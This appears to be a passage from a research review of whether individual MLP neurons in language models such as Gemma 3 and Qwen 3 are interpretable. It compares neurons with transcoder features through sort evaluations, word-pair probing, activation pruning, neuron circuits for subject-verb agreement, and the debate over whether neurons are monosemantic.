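Shabalin and Piotrowski made such a comparison with a "sort evaluation". In each trial, a judge model (Claude Haiku 4.5) reads ten passages that activate unit A and ten that activate unit B, each up to 40 tokens long. It then reads one more passage and decides whether that passage came from A or B. Guessing would be right half the time. They ran 500 trials for each configuration, once with neurons split by sign and once with transcoder features.

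The judge did about as well with neurons as with features when it saw each unit's top ten passages, but it was noticeably less accurate with neurons when it saw one passage from each of the ten buckets. So a neuron's top examples can look as coherent as a feature's even though the neuron's wider behaviour is more mixed.

The test is lenient on top examples because the judge only has to tell two neurons apart, not identify what each one responds to. Suppose neuron A responds to both recipes and court rulings, while neuron B responds to Python code. The judge will sort every passage correctly, even though A responds to two unrelated subjects. Good scores on top examples therefore don't show that each neuron has a single theme.

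The comparison across the range may also be slightly unfair to neurons. In the layer studied, a transcoder feature that closely matched a neuron was active only about a third as often as that neuron. The matching feature would probably be inactive on some of the passages in the neuron's lower buckets, so those passages would not count against the feature. Raising the neuron's activation threshold until it is active as often as the feature would show how much of the gap this explains, but it would also exclude the neuron's weaker activations without explaining them.

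To see what the mixture consists of, Shabalin and Piotrowski also took the 4,096 strongest activations in a million tokens for each of 50 neurons and grouped them by which other neurons in the layer were active at the same time. The groups were coherent. A neuron may thus have several triggers that look unrelated in one long list but separate cleanly when the examples are grouped this way. An ordinary search could easily be improved by storing the most active other neurons with each example and sorting the examples by them before reading.

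### The word-pair test

A second comparison, based on probing, shows more directly what a top list can miss. In probing, a researcher trains a simple classifier to detect a concept from the activations of one or a few units. The usual measure is AUC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it (0.5 is guessing). On 113 general tasks, such as recognising sentiment or toxic language, the best single neuron did slightly better than the best single transcoder feature in all eight models that Shabalin and Piotrowski compared directly. In Gemma 3 4B, the average AUC was 0.854 for neurons and 0.832 for transcoder features.

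Features did better than neurons on pairs of words such as "social security" and "prime factors", so Shabalin and Piotrowski built a larger test from 1,500 pairs. For each pair, half the texts contained the pair and half contained only one of its words. Across the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, the average score ranged from 0.85 to 0.89 for single neurons and from 0.96 to 0.99 for single features. Using eight neurons per pair raised the neurons' average to at least 0.98.

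These scores suggest that neurons can detect word pairs fairly well. Shabalin and Piotrowski then looked up the FineWeb example that activated each chosen unit most strongly and checked whether it contained the pair.

| Model | Unit chosen for each pair | Strongest example contains the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Neuron | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Transcoder feature | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Neuron | 0.6% |
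| Qwen 3 4B | Feature of a "Matryoshka" transcoder | 21.7% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Feature of a plain transcoder | 2.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B (mixture of experts) | Neuron in a routed expert | 20.1% |

The strongest example for the neuron that best separates "social security" from "social" and "security" alone is about something else, so someone who read only the top lists would never connect the neuron with the phrase. Still, the separation doesn't prove that the neuron represents "social security". Each layer of Gemma 3 4B has 20,480 poles to choose from, and for almost any concept, a few will correlate with it. Shabalin and Piotrowski warn that a probe can be accurate even if the unit doesn't represent the concept.

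The features' advantage also depends heavily on how the transcoder was trained. A Matryoshka transcoder is trained to work both with its full feature list and with only the first part of it. This training raised the match in Qwen from 2.6 to 21.7 per cent but did not improve AUC. The 75.6 per cent figure therefore applies to one set of transcoders, not to learned features in general.

Neurons probably do so badly on word pairs because there are thousands of pairs like "prime factors", each useful to a model but rare. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), the source of the method for choosing near misses, describes work on toy models in which common and important features got their own neurons while rarer ones shared. The mixture-of-experts result fits this explanation. Each layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B has 90,112 neurons in its routed experts, almost nine times as many as a layer of Gemma 3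 4B, so it has room for more neurons dedicated to a single feature. The router may also help by sorting the tokens.

### Do the weak activations matter?

A reader could reasonably ignore the middle of a neuron's activation range if the model hardly used it. Tigges and colleagues tested this on the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by setting weak activations to zero. For each token, the experts chosen in a layer have 4,096 neurons in total. Keeping the 320 strongest activations and setting the other 92.2 per cent to zero raised the model's loss (its prediction error) by 2.9 per cent.

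This is good evidence that most of a neuron's activations are unimportant when considered one token at a time, but it is a much weaker reason to read only the top examples. In a search of 20 million tokens, the influential region above the 97th percentile contains 600,000 tokens, and a list of 16 shows one in 37,500 of them. Sampling by quantile within that region would be a sensible compromise, because it leaves out the tokens that hardly matter but covers the rest.

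The experiment used one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated it on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The study fixed the damage at 2.9 per cent and looked for the smallest share of neurons that stayed within that limit, instead of fixing the number of neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. It also fell with size in the three other families of dense models (those without separate experts).

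But the larger models have many more neurons, so the number needed on each token rose.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

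The falling share and the rising number are both correct, but they matter for different reasons. The share helps in judging whether a neuron's weak activations can be ignored. If the largest Gemma 3 model needs 21.5 per cent of its neurons on each token, then the average neuron is needed on 21.5 per cent of tokens, or 4.3 million in a search of 20 million. That is a much wider range than the 3 per cent at each end that Tigges and colleagues describe. The number of neurons affects how much work it would take to explain a prediction. Nobody can read 286,000 descriptions to account for one token, even if every description is good.

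The mixture-of-experts figure also looks less striking once the rest of the layer is included. Goodfire's experiment kept all 512 neurons in the shared expert, which brings the total kept to 832 of 4,608, or about 18 per cent. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12 per cent of them to stay within the same loss, still well below the share that any Gemma 3 model needed.

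inneratom-ai raises a further doubt about what makes expert neurons look clean. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the strongest activations of expert neurons fell on few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens that the router sent them. Grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router made the neurons look almost as selective. In those models, much of the tidiness came from sorting the text first. inneratom-ai hadn't yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on the identity of the token.

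Removing activations may also overstate their importance. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only a few dozen of the strongest neurons in each layer of Gemma 3 4B, the error in the layer's output was larger than the output's variance, so a constant vector would have done better. They then trained a single linear map to correct the output of the remaining neurons. With this correction, the model's predictions were closer to the original's than with transcoders, although the layer's output vectors were still less accurate than the transcoders'.

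The weak activations therefore had a large combined effect, but a fixed, trained linear map applied to the strong neurons' output could make up for much of it. Many of the weak activations may therefore carry little information of their own. But the map could also be adding something the pruned neurons never contained, so the experiment can't show that the weak activations are meaningless.

### Circuits made of neurons

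A single behaviour can need very few neurons, although a whole model may need hundreds of thousands per token. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuit that makes verbs agree with their subjects in Llama 3.1 8B, meaning a small set of neurons that can reproduce this behaviour without the others. They used pairs of sentence openings such as "The parents" and "The parent", which call for "are" and "is", and harder ones with another noun between the subject and the verb ("The secretaries near the cars").

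To choose the neurons, they estimated how much each one affected the gap between the scores of the right and wrong verb forms. They kept the neurons with the largest estimated effects and set all the others to their average activation. Two measures show whether this works, and the first of them is

faithfulness = (gap with the circuit − gap with nothing) / (gap with the full model − gap with nothing)

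where "nothing" means that every neuron is at its average. If the full model has a gap of 4, the circuit alone 3.8 and nothing 0, the faithfulness is 0.95. The second measure, completeness, does the reverse. It sets the circuit's own neurons to their averages and checks that the gap disappears. About 200 neurons, or 0.04 per cent of the model's total, gave nearly perfect results on both.

Earlier comparisons found that circuits made of neurons were much larger than circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller by treating the MLP's activations as the neurons, where the earlier work had used the entries of its output vector. They closed the remaining gap with a better method of estimating effects.

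The counts of 200 and 286,000 neurons differ for two main reasons. Arora and colleagues measured only whether the model prefers "are" to "is", while inneratom-ai had it predict whatever came next. Arora and colleagues also set the other neurons to their averages, which keeps whatever those neurons add on every sentence. The small circuit therefore explains the difference between singular and plural, but not how the model came to expect a verb. Using sentences built to a template may also make the result look better than it is, although Arora and colleagues also tested a search for neurons that didn't use the matched pairs.

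The method is useful to a reader of top examples because it picks neurons by their effect on a particular token, regardless of how extreme their activations are. A neuron can belong to the agreement circuit with an activation in the middle of its range, which its top examples don't cover. A useful check would be to look up the percentile of each circuit neuron's activation on the sentences in question. If most are above the 99th percentile, the top examples are probably a fair guide to what the neurons are doing there, but if they are near the 90th, descriptions based on the top examples may be irrelevant.

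### One job or several

Researchers who call neurons clean and those who call them polysemantic are often using different tests, and the same neuron can pass one and fail another. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) lists several tests in current use, including whether a unit responds to a coherent set of inputs, whether a short description fits it, and whether it plays a single causal role.

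Cammarata focuses on what activates a neuron and why. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one trigger during training and branches out from it. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In a list of top examples, those from the first and last stages would look unrelated.

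The best argument for this view is that better tools keep showing that neurons that seemed to do several jobs do only one. An automated tool reported several unrelated jobs for a neuron about the Titanic. Many of these turned out to be cases where the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it only used earlier text. A reader who ignores the text after the activation makes the same mistake, and readers in the early studies probably made it often.

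Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 per cent figure is rough and depends on the threshold for counting weak activations, the layer, and what counts as one thing. Including weaker activations mostly adds related material. The Titanic neuron also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats. In the small samples examined most closely, about 97 per cent of strong activations were not arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata also prefers to judge each neuron on its own scale rather than apply the same percentiles to all of them.

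The weak point of the 90 per cent figure is the word "related". Given enough intermediate steps, a person can connect almost any two triggers, and the connection between "iy" and "do it yourself" is convincing mainly because someone watched the neuron develop. As a control, raters could judge a mix of passage pairs, some from the same neuron and some from two different neurons, without knowing which were which. If they found a connection nearly as often in the pairs from different neurons, the 90 per cent figure would be little evidence that a neuron's triggers are related. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the figure.

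Tigges and colleagues use a more formal version of the same idea. They group a neuron's activations by which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, and call each group a mode. Most neurons had either one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the causal effect. They accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic, and one of their cases is a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for "Tornado". Because that mode is rare, a short list of the neuron's top examples could easily include only Colorado.

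Shone and Dunlap examine what a neuron contributes rather than what activates it. Their neuron for "John", which activates on both a password cracker and a Gospel writer, would fail any test based on the similarity of its inputs. But it adds the same name in both cases, so later layers have no separate meanings to distinguish. A neuron that added two unrelated concepts at once, such as "John" and "violet", would cause confusion, because one would be wrong wherever the other was needed. Shone and Dunlap found this in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled.

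That is a strong but narrow reply to the oldest objection to neurons. The 1 per cent is a share of sampled cases, not of neurons. The finding also doesn't make it easier to predict which inputs will activate the neuron, since doing so still requires describing two very different kinds of text, and possibly more that the search missed.

There is also a theoretical argument that each neuron has one function. *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues that a well-trained model compresses many features into the residual stream but not into its neurons, because doing both would create too much interference. Compression is much more necessary in the stream. In OLMo-7B, for instance, 352,256 neurons all write to a vector of 4,096 numbers. On this view, a neuron can respond to a mixture because features overlap in the stream it reads, even though the neuron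 itself has one function.

Researchers who still consider neurons the wrong unit also have good evidence. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) describe polysemanticity as a key barrier to interpreting language models. *NeuronScope* (2026) assumes that one description can't cover a neuron, so it splits the neuron's activations into several groups by meaning and describes each group. Together, these descriptions predicted the neurons' activations significantly better than single descriptions did. This result is hard to reconcile with each neuron having only one function, unless most of the groups are offshoots in Cammarata's sense.

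Shabalin and Piotrowski report that when Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", no neuron in layer 22 represents the colour by itself. Three polysemantic neurons are active together, and the transcoder has a clean feature for "red" that combines a few neurons. Reading the top examples of each of the three neurons separately would be a slow way to discover that the model was representing a colour. Learned features are most useful for specific concepts that have no dedicated neuron, such as this one or the word pairs.

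Nobody knows how many of these extra features are really in the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders, each with about a million features, that differed only in their random starting point. Only 22,000 features appeared in both, hardly more than the layer's 20,480 neuron poles, and about half of those closely matched a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model represents the features for "red" and for word pairs, or whether the transcoder has merely found a convenient way to describe the model.

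A neuron can be easy to interpret and still be only one of many that a behaviour needs. Shone and Dunlap found that the many neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represent concepts related to it, but even a perfect description of the "John" neuron would explain only a small part of how Llama recalls who wrote the fourth Gospel.
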